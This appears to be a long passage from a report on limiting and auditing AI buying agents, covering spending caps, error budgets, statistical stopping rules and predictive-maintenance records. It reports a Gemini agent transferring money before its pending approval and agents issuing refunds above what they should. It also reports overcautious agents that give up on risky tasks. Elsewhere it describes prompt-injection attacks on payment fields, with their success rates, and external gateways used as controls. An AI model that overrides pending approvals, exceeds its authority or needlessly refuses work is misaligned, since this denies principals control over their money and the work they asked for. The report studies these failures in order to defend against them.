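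When an agent gives part of its budget to another agent, its own budget should shrink by the same amount. *Agent Contracts* (2026) states the general rule that the agents' combined spending can't exceed the whole system's budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, applies this rule by subtracting each new agent's allowance from its parent agent's. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative allowances, so an agent that gave another −$100 would have gained $100 itself. The developers fixed this in the next version.

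A principal can also forbid an agent to delegate at all. This rule is easier to check, and it is probably the better choice for an agent that only reorders coffee.

### Reserving money before paying

A running total can fail even with a single agent if two purchases arrive at once. Blackburn and colleagues, executives at the identity and payments company ChainIT, describe a procurement agent that can spend $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month with approved cloud-service suppliers. Late in the month, it has $5,000 of its monthly limit left and proposes two $4,000 payments at the same moment. If the software checks both against the balance before subtracting either, both pass, and the agent overspends by $3,000.

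Their system prevents this by reserving the money before it authorises a payment. It checks the balance and sets aside $4,000 in one step that no other request can interrupt. Only $1,000 then remains for the other proposal, so the system refuses it. The paper describes a company's own design and reports no tests, but reserving funds is a long-established technique in databases, and AESP does it too.

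Deciding when to release a reservation is harder. *Agent Contracts* returns unused money to a shared pool, which is sensible if the money is in fact unused. Zhu and Wang give an example where it isn't. Two agents share authority for two payments, one each. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns the allowance. The second agent spends it, and then the first agent's original payment goes through, which makes three payments on an authority for two.

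Under Zhu and Wang's rule, an uncertain payment keeps counting against the budget until there is proof that it went through or never will. The passage of time doesn't count as proof, so a lost reply can tie up money the agent needs for something else, possibly for good.

The same problem limits what expiry and revocation can do. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel business that pauses its agent after a $200 hotel payment gets no reply. The pause stops new requests, but the payment may still be waiting at the payment company and go through minutes later. Wang notes that freezing an agent in AESP also doesn't recall payments it has already signed. A principal who revokes an agent's authority should therefore expect payments already in progress to go through.

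### When the limit changes partway through

A limit can also fail because the agent is using an old copy of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the hypothetical example of a company whose agent is buying server hardware. The company authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000, and the agent checks this limit once, at the start. During the negotiation, which takes several days, somebody at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent doesn't check again and agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller acted in good faith, so the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

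Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking the agent's authority at every step that needs it, particularly after a delay or a hand-off. They also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. Checking at the moment of commitment would have been enough in this case, because the new limit was already in the system.

Checking a live system every time can be slow, so Blackburn and colleagues allow low-risk payments to rely on a recent copy of the agent's status, up to a maximum age. New payees and large amounts need a live check. A principal can work out the risk that relying on a copy adds. If a copy can be an hour old, a cut in the limit may take an hour to take effect, and the agent can spend up to the old limit in that time.

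Up-to-date information isn't always enough, though. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on simulated banking tasks, an agent running on Gemini had a manager's approval to transfer $43,650. It then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800 and asked for a new approval. It checked the request, saw that it was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway 85 seconds later. The manager approved it about three minutes after the transfer. In another attempt at the same task, a Gemini agent waited for the approval. The simulated bank didn't block the early transfer, so whether the money moved before approval depended entirely on the model.

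### Enforcing limits outside the model

A principal can write "never spend more than $500" in the agent's instructions, but the model has to interpret that sentence along with everything else it reads, including sellers' pages. However often the model obeys, the instruction doesn't make a larger payment impossible. Muruaga argues that a model shouldn't police itself, and that separate software should check each action before it happens. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares this to managing staff, where a company uses permissions and approvals to control what people can do, not how they think.

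An agent can be limited to proposing payments, while separate software, often called a gateway, holds the payment credentials, checks the limits, reserves the money and then pays. In AESP, the gateway reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself and ignores what the agent says they are. The agent also can't edit the spending totals or approve its own requests.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested an enforced spending limit with a request for a $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed to someone more senior. When the refund tool had no limit, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced a $500 limit, no refund above $500 went through. However, only one attempt hit the limit, so most of the difference came from how the agents behaved. Two other set-ups divided the work among several agents and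 handled the request correctly in 57 and 54 of 60 trials, but neither would have stopped a $1,200 refund if a model had tried to issue one.

Muruaga's test inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker fully controlled the model, so the test didn't depend on the model misbehaving by itself. In the banking tasks, attacks that sent money out succeeded 75% of the time without the external checks and never with them. A rule against combining certain actions, not a spending limit, stopped these attacks, but it worked because the model couldn't override it.

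This protection lowered the agents' task completion rate across four types of task, by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest setting and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. A principal who enforces limits this way should expect to lose some legitimate purchases, and may want to keep a person available to review the blocked ones.

External limits also work only if the agent has no other way to pay. Wang states this as an assumption of AESP, and Nandi and colleagues warn about any second credential that bypasses the payment service. Even a carefully built gateway does little to protect a household whose agent can also pay with a card saved in a browser.

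### What a limit can't judge

In nine of the refund trials with the $500 limit, the agent gave the customer an inappropriate partial refund within the limit. Software that only checks amounts wouldn't stop this. Muruaga states that *Bounded Agents* doesn't assess whether a permitted action is the right one. In one set of 510 simulated attacks, each using a single harmful action, 60.4% still succeeded because the action was within the agent's authority. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems in agent payments.

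More detailed limits can rule out some bad purchases. A ban on nonrefundable fares would have stopped the flights in Wagman's family holiday example, but the hotel 40 minutes from the beach would have been allowed unless somebody had thought to set a maximum distance. The principal has to foresee each mistake, and every extra rule also blocks some purchases that would have been fine.

A lower cap reduces the most an agent can waste, but it doesn't improve the agent's choices. If an agent with a monthly cap of $25,000 spends $20,000 a month, and a quarter of that spending goes to things nobody needs, it wastes $60,000 a year without reaching its cap.

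## The theory of error budgets

A spending cap can't reduce waste that stays below it, so a principal also needs an error budget, which limits mistakes instead of spending. The idea comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services.

### How Google uses error budgets

Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how an error budget works. Product managers set a target for how reliable a service should be each quarter, and a monitoring system measures how reliable it actually is. The error budget is the shortfall that the target allows. Developers can release new versions as long as some of the budget is left. Once failures have used it up, releases stop for a while and work shifts to making the service more reliable.

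*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets an error budget for an imaginary online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks and the target is a 99.9% success rate, the budget is 1,000 errors. A team that exceeds it halts all changes except urgent and security fixes. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate the cause.

People can keep playing while changes are frozen. The freeze helps because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages. With a buying agent, the purchases themselves are the risk, so the equivalent of a freeze is to reduce the agent's authority, such as by lowering its spending cap or requiring approval for every order.

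Google treats the reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because extra reliability costs money and slows down new features. Similarly, a factory purchasing agent that never orders an unneeded bearing is almost certainly waiting too long and letting pumps fail. At the costs assumed for the pumps, an agent can be right to order even when 19 out of 20 such orders turn out to be unneeded. The budget for unneeded orders should therefore be based on those costs, and 1% would be too low here.

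Error budgets also work at Google partly because developers don't want their launches delayed. A buying agent has no launches to delay, so any incentive applies to the people who build and run it.

### Separate budgets for separate errors

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) extends the error budget to AI agents in companies. The budget is (1 − target) × the number of decisions, so a 99% target allows 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. Actions based on made-up information, breaches of policy, actions outside the agent's scope and cost overruns all count against the same budget. The agent has less autonomy as the remaining budget shrinks. The paper proposes this rule but doesn't test it.

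Pooling all errors into one budget is a mistake because it can hide a high error rate in a small group of fields. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in the fields of a payment or an email while reading text an attacker may have planted. Fields that decide where something goes, such as the recipient's account, made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% budget across all fields could therefore allow errors in about 8% of these destination fields. In one test, the overall error rate was 2.9%, well within a pooled 10% budget, even though every attacked destination field was let through.

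A buying agent needs at least four budgets. For the factory with 200 pumps, they might look like this:

| Error | What to measure | Possible budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded orders | Number, and money lost | 15 a month |
| Missed needs | Number, and money lost | 3 a quarter |
| Wrong orders | Share of orders, and money lost | 1% |
| Breaches of authority | Every breach, whatever the amount | None completed |

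A budget of 15 unneeded orders a month leaves room for chance. If the agent orders on every alarm, it makes about 10 unneeded orders in an average month. It would exceed a budget of 10 in 39% of months even if nothing had changed. It would exceed a budget of 15 in only 4% of months, but in more than 80% if the false-alarm rate doubled.

Counting errors helps to spot a change in how the agent behaves, but it gives an order for the wrong coffee the same weight as an order for the wrong compressor. Adding up the money lost corrects this, but one expensive accident can dominate the total for months. It makes sense to keep a budget for each, and to act when either runs out.

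### Whether breaches should have a budget

A forecasting error is different from a breach of authority. A principal who lets an agent act on forecasts has accepted that some will be wrong, but has not agreed to purchases from a forbidden supplier.

Some software gives breaches a budget anyway. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, until it recovers. This threshold is weak for purchasing, because an agent might take a hundred other actions, such as searching, opening pages and comparing prices, for each order it places. If every order broke the rules and nothing else did, the violation rate would be just under 1% and the tool would not restrict the agent.

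*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes hard rules from soft ones. An agent breaks its contract if it violates a hard rule even once, but it may violate a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps. Google similarly distinguishes a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures from one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Engineers can fix the picture problem while the app runs, but the leak justifies taking the app down.

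Organizations have practical reasons to tolerate a few breaches. Rules are ambiguous, limits change during a negotiation, and an agent that places thousands of orders will eventually break a rule. If every breach ended the agent's authority, staff would be tempted to loosen the rules or record breaches as something else.

A budget of zero can mean that any completed breach stops the agent only until someone has explained what happened. If separate software enforces the limits, a completed breach also reveals a flaw in that software, whether the purchase was for $10 or $10,000. Blocked attempts are less serious because no money has moved, so they can have a small budget of their own. If the agent overreaches in a way that no rule prohibited, such as by buying a nonrefundable fare, it is probably best to count the first instance as a wrong order and then add a rule to cover it.

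### What 300 correct orders prove

Suppose an auditor checks 300 orders and finds none that are wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 correct orders in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* orders with no errors, the upper bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

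Errors in the sample increase the number of orders an auditor must check. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 473 orders if one is wrong and 628 if two are. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 orders even if none are wrong.

Letting the pump agent order bearings without asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of the orders are wrong. Certifying that limit takes about 300 orders, and the agent places about 13 a month if it orders on every alarm, so collecting them takes nearly two years. A household that buys coffee twice a month would need more than twelve years. Rahman and colleagues had the same problem with passwords and other credentials. They needed about 300 examples to certify a 1% limit but had 91, which supported a limit of about 3%.

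The calculation also assumes that the orders are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred correct orders of the same bearing from the same supplier provide very little evidence of whether the agent can choose a compressor.

### Stopping rules and their false alarms

A principal can't wait two years to react to errors, so the budget needs a stopping rule. Suppose the tolerated error rate is 1% and the principal looks at 100 orders at a time. The table gives the chance that the rule stops the agent within those 100 orders.

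| Stop at | True error rate 1% | True error rate 2% | True error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| Second error | 26% | 60% | 96% |
| Third error | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| Fourth error | 2% | 14% | 74% |

Stopping an agent at its third error looks like a reasonable compromise. This rule halts an acceptable agent about 8% of the time and catches an agent with a 5% error rate about 88% of the time. It catches an agent much less often when the error rate is only twice what the principal allowed.

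Over ten batches of 100 orders, the rule has a 56% chance of stopping an acceptable agent at least once. The first response to a stop should therefore be a review or a temporary return to approvals, rather than ending the agent's authority.

Approvals take up people's time, though. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as drawing on three budgets, for money, reliability and human attention. If a company's forty agents all exceed their error budgets in the same week, a supervisor who must approve every order will either delay orders or stop reading them. According to Google's *AI in SRE*, agents that operate Google's services start with human approval and gain autonomy in steps. Before an agent acts, a risk check considers the remaining error budget, among other factors.

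### Tests that allow constant checking

Waiting for batches of 100 orders is also slow. A manager watching a dashboard will want to act as soon as the figures look bad, or extend the agent's authority as soon as they look good. But the 95% bound holds only if the manager chose the sample size beforehand. A manager who checks after every order and stops when the figures look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

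Sequential tests solve this problem. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, compares two error rates after each order. To distinguish 1% from 5%, the principal starts with a score of 1. Each correct order multiplies the score by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The agent stops if the score reaches 20. This happens if two of its first seven orders are wrong, or three of its first 47. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long it runs and however often anyone checks the score.

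The drawback is that correct orders lower the score, so an agent with a good record can make more mistakes before it is stopped. After 100 correct orders the score is about 0.016, and five wrong orders in quick succession would then be needed to stop the agent. A principal worried about sudden deterioration can keep the score from falling below 1, but then loses the lifetime limit on false alarms.

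Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a more general form of this method for certifying that an agent is reliable enough. They simulated 8,000 agents whose true success rate was exactly 80%, so none should have been certified as better than 80%. At most 4.7% were, within the 5% limit. However, a certificate stays valid once issued, and in one check it remained valid after 340 failures in a row. It was still correct about the earlier evidence, but treating it as permission to keep spending would be absurd. A principal therefore needs one test for granting authority and another for withdrawing it.

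*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same mathematics for audits in which each result influences what the auditor checks next.

### Audit samples and missed needs

No one can check every order when an agent places thousands, but a random sample of 300 gives the same 1% bound whether the agent placed 3,000 orders or 300,000. The sample has to be random, because checking only orders that customers complained about or returned would give a misleading error rate. Someone other than the agent has to judge the sampled orders, using a log detailed enough to reconstruct each one.

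Random samples contain few rare orders. If one order in a hundred is above $5,000, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, too few to show much about errors in large orders. Checking every large order and sampling the small ones is better.

Sampling orders doesn't find missed needs, because the sample leaves out purchases the agent should have made but didn't. In *CORA*, a study of agents that operate phones, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 had a harm rate of only 0.4% on risky tasks but handled just 37.5% of them correctly, which they attribute to extreme caution or giving up early. Similarly, a buying agent could meet its budgets for unneeded orders, wrong orders and breaches by buying nothing.

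Sampling the decisions not to order is possible but inefficient. In the pump example, about 187 pumps a month raise no alarm, and on average only one in 470 of these needs a bearing. An inspector who examined 300 of them would have a more than 50% chance of finding none that did. Checking pumps that came close to raising an alarm would probably find more missed needs, but would give a biased estimate of how common they are.

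Starting from the needs is more practical. The factory can record every breakdown and every emergency purchase, then check whether the agent had ordered the part. If the agent had done so for 29 needs in a row, the factory could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10%. At four needs a month, this takes about seven months. In a household, someone has to tell the agent when the coffee runs out. If people just go to the shop instead, the miss goes unrecorded and the agent looks better than it is.

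### Starting again after an update

A record of 300 correct orders is evidence only about the model version that placed them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested which products shopping agents chose from a page of options. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's choices shifted substantially between products, even though the shopper's needs had not changed. The preview had favoured products in the bottom row, while the official version favoured those in the top row.

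The count should therefore restart after an update. This is a serious problem for the pump agent, because its supplier will almost certainly replace the model before the agent has placed 300 orders. The factory could keep the old version, if the supplier lets it, or run the new model on past cases and compare its choices with orders that people have already checked. Testing on past cases takes hours instead of years, but it can't show how sellers will respond to the new model, so a lower spending limit for the first few months is still sensible.

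Conditions also change while the model stays the same, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends retesting agents at regular intervals. It also argues that a 90% success rate may be fine for an assistant whose work somebody checks but unacceptable for an agent that works alone.

### Errors shared by many copies

Fifty factories running the same pump agent could together collect 300 orders in about two weeks. This would solve the problem of slow counting if the copies made mistakes independently, but they often don't.

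Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to pairs of agents running the same model, with the first agent handing its work to the second. The agents failed 39% and 37% of the tasks. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%. When at least one agent failed, the other failed too in 90% of cases. Some of this overlap may come from the first agent passing on bad work, but failures also overlapped heavily when the agents worked separately. Replacing the second model with one from another company reduced the overlap from 90% to 79%. Whether two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference.

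Other research suggests that changing supplier gives limited protection. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

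In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model provided only as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters. If buying errors were as strongly correlated, 300 correct orders from ten copies facing the same 30 situations would count as about 42 independent orders, and the upper bound on the error rate would be around 7% instead of 1%. Copies that face different situations provide better evidence, but a misleading page from a common supplier would affect all of them.

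Separate error budgets for each agent also fail when many agents make the same error at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each place one order a day, with an average error rate of 1%. They might make about ten wrong orders every day, or none for 99 days and then 1,000 in one morning. In the second case, each copy has made only one error, so a rule that stops an agent at its third error wouldn't stop any of them. The principal, or the company that supplies the agent, needs to count errors across all copies and have an automatic way to stop them together.

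### Conformal risk control

The stopping rules above react to errors after the agent has made them. Conformal risk control tries to keep the error rate within a budget by deciding which actions the agent may take alone. Software gives each proposed action a risk score, and people label a set of past actions as harmful or harmless. The method then picks the highest score threshold at which:

(harmful actions allowed + 1)/(labelled actions + 1) ≤ the budget

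With 300 labelled actions and a 1% budget, the threshold may let through at most two harmful ones. The audit of 300 orders allowed none. The threshold's limit is looser because it keeps the average error rate within 1% but doesn't give 95% confidence that the actual rate is below 1%.

Feng and colleagues used this method to decide when a phone agent should act and when it should reconsider, ask or stop. On 150 risky tasks, their system handled 80% correctly, compared with 44% for the phone agent AutoGLM alone. Its rate of unnecessary interruptions was 19% on the risky tasks and 0.4% on 150 ordinary ones. But its harm rate was 4.4%, slightly higher than AutoGLM's 3.6%. A risk budget only caps harm, so a system can stay within it and still do more harm than the one it replaced.

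The meaning of an error budget also depends on which actions are in the denominator. Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system holds back. If an agent proposes 1,000 orders and places 200 of them without approval, ten wrong orders among those 200 would meet a 1% budget, even though 5% of the orders it placed were wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead measures risk only among the outputs the system releases, which is closer to what a principal would want to know.

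Rahman and colleagues gave each type of field its own budget and tested this on recorded work from six models under attack. Attacks succeeded 39.7% of the time without protection and never with it. But the share of tasks completed fell from 35% to 10% when the system rejected suspicious actions. Restoring a trusted value where one was available raised completion to 25%. The system also blocked or changed 31% of the harmless fields.

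The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the labelled ones, and attackers have a reason to make theirs different. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text, a simpler defence with a fixed threshold let attackers change 4.8% of all destination fields on average, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating their own method on the new attacks kept it within its 2% budget, but with a weak detector it then interfered with 84% of the harmless fields.

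## Field records of maintenance alarms and automatic stock ordering

Scania, the Swedish truck maker, has twice published records from its trucks and invited researchers to predict which trucks needed work. Both times it set a price for each kind of mistake, so researchers could calculate how much their mistakes would have cost as well as how often their predictions were right.

### Scania's air pressure data

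The first competition, in 2016, covered faults in the system that supplies compressed air for a truck's brakes and gear changes. Scania's *IDA2016Challenge* (2017) set the cost of a needless workshop check at 10 and that of a missed fault, which might cause a breakdown, at 500. A mechanic should therefore check any truck with more than about a 2% chance of a fault (10/510), by the threshold formula.

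| Entry | Needless checks | Missed faults | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Nascimento | 542 | 9 | 551 | 9,920 |
| Gondek, Hafner and Sampson | 490 | 12 | 502 | 10,900 |
| Garnaik and colleagues | 398 | 15 | 413 | 11,480 |

The winners made the most errors of the three teams. Compared with the third-placed team, they ordered 144 more needless checks, which cost 1,440, but caught six more faults, which saved 3,000. A budget that counted all errors equally would have reversed the ranking.

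The test set had 16,000 cases, so checking every truck would have cost a little under 160,000. The winning model cut this by about 94%. However, the trucks without an air pressure fault had failures in other components, and Scania's experts had selected which data to release. The results show how well a model can distinguish one kind of fault from another, but not how often it would raise an alarm on a truck with nothing wrong.

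### Component X

The second dataset is closer to a buying agent's problem. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) covers a single engine component, which Scania doesn't name. Models predict how soon the component will fail by sorting trucks into five classes, from class 0, for failure more than 48 time steps away, to class 4, for failure at most six steps away.

Scania's experts set a cost for every combination of forecast and outcome. A needless check costs 7 to 10, depending on how urgent the alarm was. Calling a truck healthy when it is approaching failure costs 200 to 500, depending on how close the failure is. Raising an alarm but putting a truck that is about to fail in the less urgent class 2 still costs 300.

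The test set has 5,045 trucks, and 142 of them are within 48 steps of failure. At Scania's prices, never checking any truck costs 56,100 and treating every truck as about to fail costs 49,671, so a forecast is only useful if acting on it costs less than either.

Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) reduced the cost to 37,733 in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*. Their model missed 14 of the 142 faulty trucks and flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy ones, so only 128 of its 3,275 alarms (3.9%) were correct. Kim and Kim (2026) reduced the cost slightly further in *Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X*, using a model that first separates healthy trucks from faulty ones and then grades the faulty ones.

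| Policy | Cost on the test trucks | Compared with checking every truck |
|---|---|---|
| Check no trucks | 56,100 | 13% more |
| Check every truck | 49,671 | |
| Best earlier result, from 2024 | 39,123 | 21% less |
| Dimidov and colleagues | 37,733 | 24% less |
| Kim and Kim | 36,314 | 27% less |

These savings are much smaller than the 94% in the air pressure competition. One 2024 entry, by Carpentier and colleagues, scored exactly 49,671, which suggests that its model flagged every truck. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that their method raises so many false alarms that it resembles routine preventive maintenance.

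At Scania's prices, acting on the alarms is still worthwhile. Missing one of the 142 trucks costs 395 on average, so a check is worth making when the chance of failure is above about 2.5%, and 3.9% of the alarms were correct.

That conclusion depends on a needless check being cheap. If each false alarm cost 16 instead of about 10, acting on this model's alarms would cost more than never checking a truck. An agent that orders a new component on every alarm could easily push the cost of a false alarm past 16. Kharazian and colleagues are unclear about what the cost covers. They describe the low end of the range as the cost of needlessly changing the component, but then define the same figures as the cost of an unnecessary check.

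Automatic ordering can also add the cost of duplicate parts when an alarm repeats during one fault. An agent that doesn't check its open orders may buy three bearings after three alarms, although a mechanic would probably visit only once. Wang and colleagues, who compared detectors of bearing faults, note that their cost model doesn't account for any added cost from repeated alarms during one fault.

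### When the forecasts were less useful than they looked

Yang and Iqbal (2025), in *Cost-Optimised Machine Learning Model Comparison for Predictive Maintenance*, trained seven types of model on the Component X data. In their test, which used different trucks from the official test, never checking a truck cost an average of 8.62 per truck. Only two of their models did better. A random forest cost 8.59, and a vote among three models cost 8.37, which was 3% less than never checking.

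The random forest classified 97% of trucks correctly by labelling almost all of them healthy. Despite this accuracy, a fleet owner who bought it would save almost nothing.

The models were also poor at timing. Of the 82 test trucks in the three middle classes, the model of Dimidov and colleagues classified only one correctly. Kim and Kim attribute this to the penalties for misclassification. The penalty for putting a moderately worn truck in the most urgent class is less than 10, whereas the penalty for putting a truck that is about to fail in a milder class is at least 200, so a model that minimises the total penalty classifies nearly every doubtful case as urgent. This does little harm if the next step is an inspection, but it would not help an agent choose between express delivery and next month's routine order.

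Kim and Kim's model had the lower cost even though it recognised fewer imminent failures. It put 77% of the trucks that were about to fail in the most urgent class, compared with 85% for Dimidov and colleagues' model. It must have saved money elsewhere, most likely through fewer needless checks. A principal who cares more about breakdowns than Scania's prices imply might therefore prefer Dimidov and colleagues' model, despite its higher cost.

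The model of Dimidov and colleagues raised false alarms on 16% of the healthy trucks it had trained on but 64% of those in the test set. Part of the gap probably arises because Scania's test histories stop at a random point, while its training histories run to the end of the study. A buying agent will face the same problem, because it always has to decide partway through a machine's life.

*Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* replaces the five classes with two, healthy and at risk, and sets the alarm threshold using Scania's prices. This is closer to an agent's decision about whether to order a part.

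### Twenty years of policy in the US military

No one repaired a truck based on the forecasts in these studies, but the US military has tried to act on forecasts, with less success than its policies called for. The Department of Defense, which spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems, first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Military Readiness* (2022). The report cites a finding by the department's inspector general that the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

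Some of the reasons were organisational. None of the services had given one office the authority, staff and money to run the programme. Maintenance crews were overworked, and crews at one site said that recording predictive work separately took time away from urgent repairs. Crews also had reason to worry that saving hours through better forecasts could lead to job cuts, because the services use past maintenance hours to decide how many maintainers they need. An Army unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting its maintenance schedules, and the Army had to exempt it from staff reductions.

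Crews also distrusted the forecasts, sometimes with good reason. In the Navy's first demonstration aboard a ship, the crew didn't act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who acted on the prompts more often in a second demonstration on the same ship. GAO doesn't say how often the crew acted, and we can't tell which change mattered more because the Navy made both together.

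If an agent had been ordering parts without approval, the crew could not have ignored bad prompts. In the first demonstration, the agent would have bought parts on the basis of faulty algorithms. In the second, it might have avoided some delays. A principal could learn which of these situations they are in by running a trial period in which people see the forecasts but the agent can't yet order.

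Army officials credit predictive maintenance with preventing four serious aircraft accidents, and the Navy and Marine Corps estimate that it prevented 29 emergency landings. These figures may well be right, but they depend on estimates of what would have happened without it. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had caused the improvements.

The services have since made more progress in assigning responsibility than in measuring results. By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations, including all four that called for a single responsible office. Six of the seven still open concern measuring or monitoring results. The Navy now has a dashboard and annual reporting for its programme, while the Army expects to develop its measures in 2027.

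Civilian fleets have also been slow to adopt predictive maintenance. In a 2025 survey of heavy-duty repair businesses by Fullbay, a software company, 12% of respondents had introduced it in the past year, according to the trade magazine Fleet Maintenance. Among those repairing their own fleets, the figure was 29%. Fullbay's chief executive said that everyone was asking about predictive maintenance but no one knew what it meant.

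### Ordering parts before anything breaks

The military's supply rules were another obstacle. Units generally have to hand in a broken part before they get a replacement, because depots repair the old parts and issue them again. This rule limits unneeded orders, since a unit can't easily claim a need without a broken part to show. But it also prevents units from ordering parts based on a forecast. The Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for their pilot projects, so that units could hand in working parts that were expected to fail soon based on sensor data.

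Ordering early can also use up the supply. The Air Force chose components of the KC-135, a refuelling aircraft, for predictive maintenance partly because it had enough spares. Three years later, there were no spares left for those components.

Some of the extra demand is temporary, because units are ordering parts this month instead of next. The rest can be permanent. If a part would last ten months and a unit always replaces it after eight, the unit needs 1.5 parts a year instead of 1.2, or 25% more. GAO points out that predictive maintenance can also reduce demand where the old schedule replaced parts too often.

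A spending cap wouldn't have prevented the KC-135 shortage, because each order could have been affordable and reasonable. If fifty factories let agents order bearings early from the same supplier, one factory's well-timed order may leave another with a stopped pump and no spare. An agent that orders scarce parts therefore needs a limit on how many it holds or how early it buys, as well as a spending limit.

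### Would the old part have failed?

In the Component X data, Kharazian and colleagues label a component as failed if a workshop changed or repaired it, and as healthy otherwise. A component that a cautious mechanic changed too soon therefore counts as a failure, and a model's alarm that predicted the change counts as correct.

Counting every replaced part as a failure is a tolerable approximation while people decide what to replace. It becomes a serious problem when an agent's orders lead to the repairs. Suppose an agent orders 20 bearings and fitters install all of them, though only five of the old ones were badly worn. The repair record shows 20 failures, so the agent appears to have been right every time, when only 25% of the bearings were needed. If the factory then trains the next model on this record, that model will learn to order bearings unnecessarily.

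Scania's data have two more limits. They include only trucks with a complete service history in Scania's own network, and the company may have altered the repair frequencies to protect confidential information. The data are useful for comparing models on the same trucks, but they don't give fleet owners a reliable failure rate.

Testing the old part is a better check. In aviation and rail, workshops use the term "no fault found" when a part removed as faulty works in testing. The share of removals that end this way can be a misleading measure of unneeded orders. A fault that appears only in heat or vibration may not show up on a test bench, so a needed replacement can look unneeded. Predictive maintenance is also supposed to remove parts while they still work, so a bearing that passes its test might have failed a week later or lasted another two years.

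Where wear is visible, measuring it gives more information than recording a pass or a fail. The military's rule about handing in old parts would make this easy, because the depots receive the parts anyway. A company could do the same by having its agent's suppliers or fitters return and inspect a random sample of the parts they replace.

GAO gives no false-alarm rate for any of the services. The nearest figure in its review comes from an unnamed airline, which claims that more than 95% of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. GAO doesn't say how the airline checked this or how many failures came without a prompt. The airline's forecasts are not necessarily far better than those for Component X, despite the gap between 95% and 3.9%, because software that raises an alarm only when a failure is nearly certain may miss many failures.

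### Automatic ordering in shops

Retailers have more experience of letting software order stock. A replenishment system forecasts the sales of each product, subtracts the stock that the shop already has, and proposes or places an order for the rest. Unneeded orders are easier to spot than in maintenance, because the goods stay on the shelf. Ordering too little can distort later forecasts, because an empty shelf produces no sales. A system that bases its forecasts only on past sales may then predict lower demand and order even less.

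The stock figures can be wrong too. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from one retailer's 37 shops and found that 65% didn't match the actual stock. The system fails to order what is needed when a record overstates the stock, and orders unnecessarily when a record understates it. Better forecasts wouldn't fix either error. Household agents have the same problem but lack a retailer's stock counts to correct it.

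Many retailers let managers change automatic stock orders. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied how managers did this in five supermarkets, covering 19,417 combinations of product and shop. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They took into account the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which the software ignored.

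In this case the overrides revealed a cost missing from the software's calculations. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. If people keep changing an agent's orders in the same direction, the agent's instructions probably leave something out, and it is better for the principal to correct the instructions than to have someone make the same change every week.

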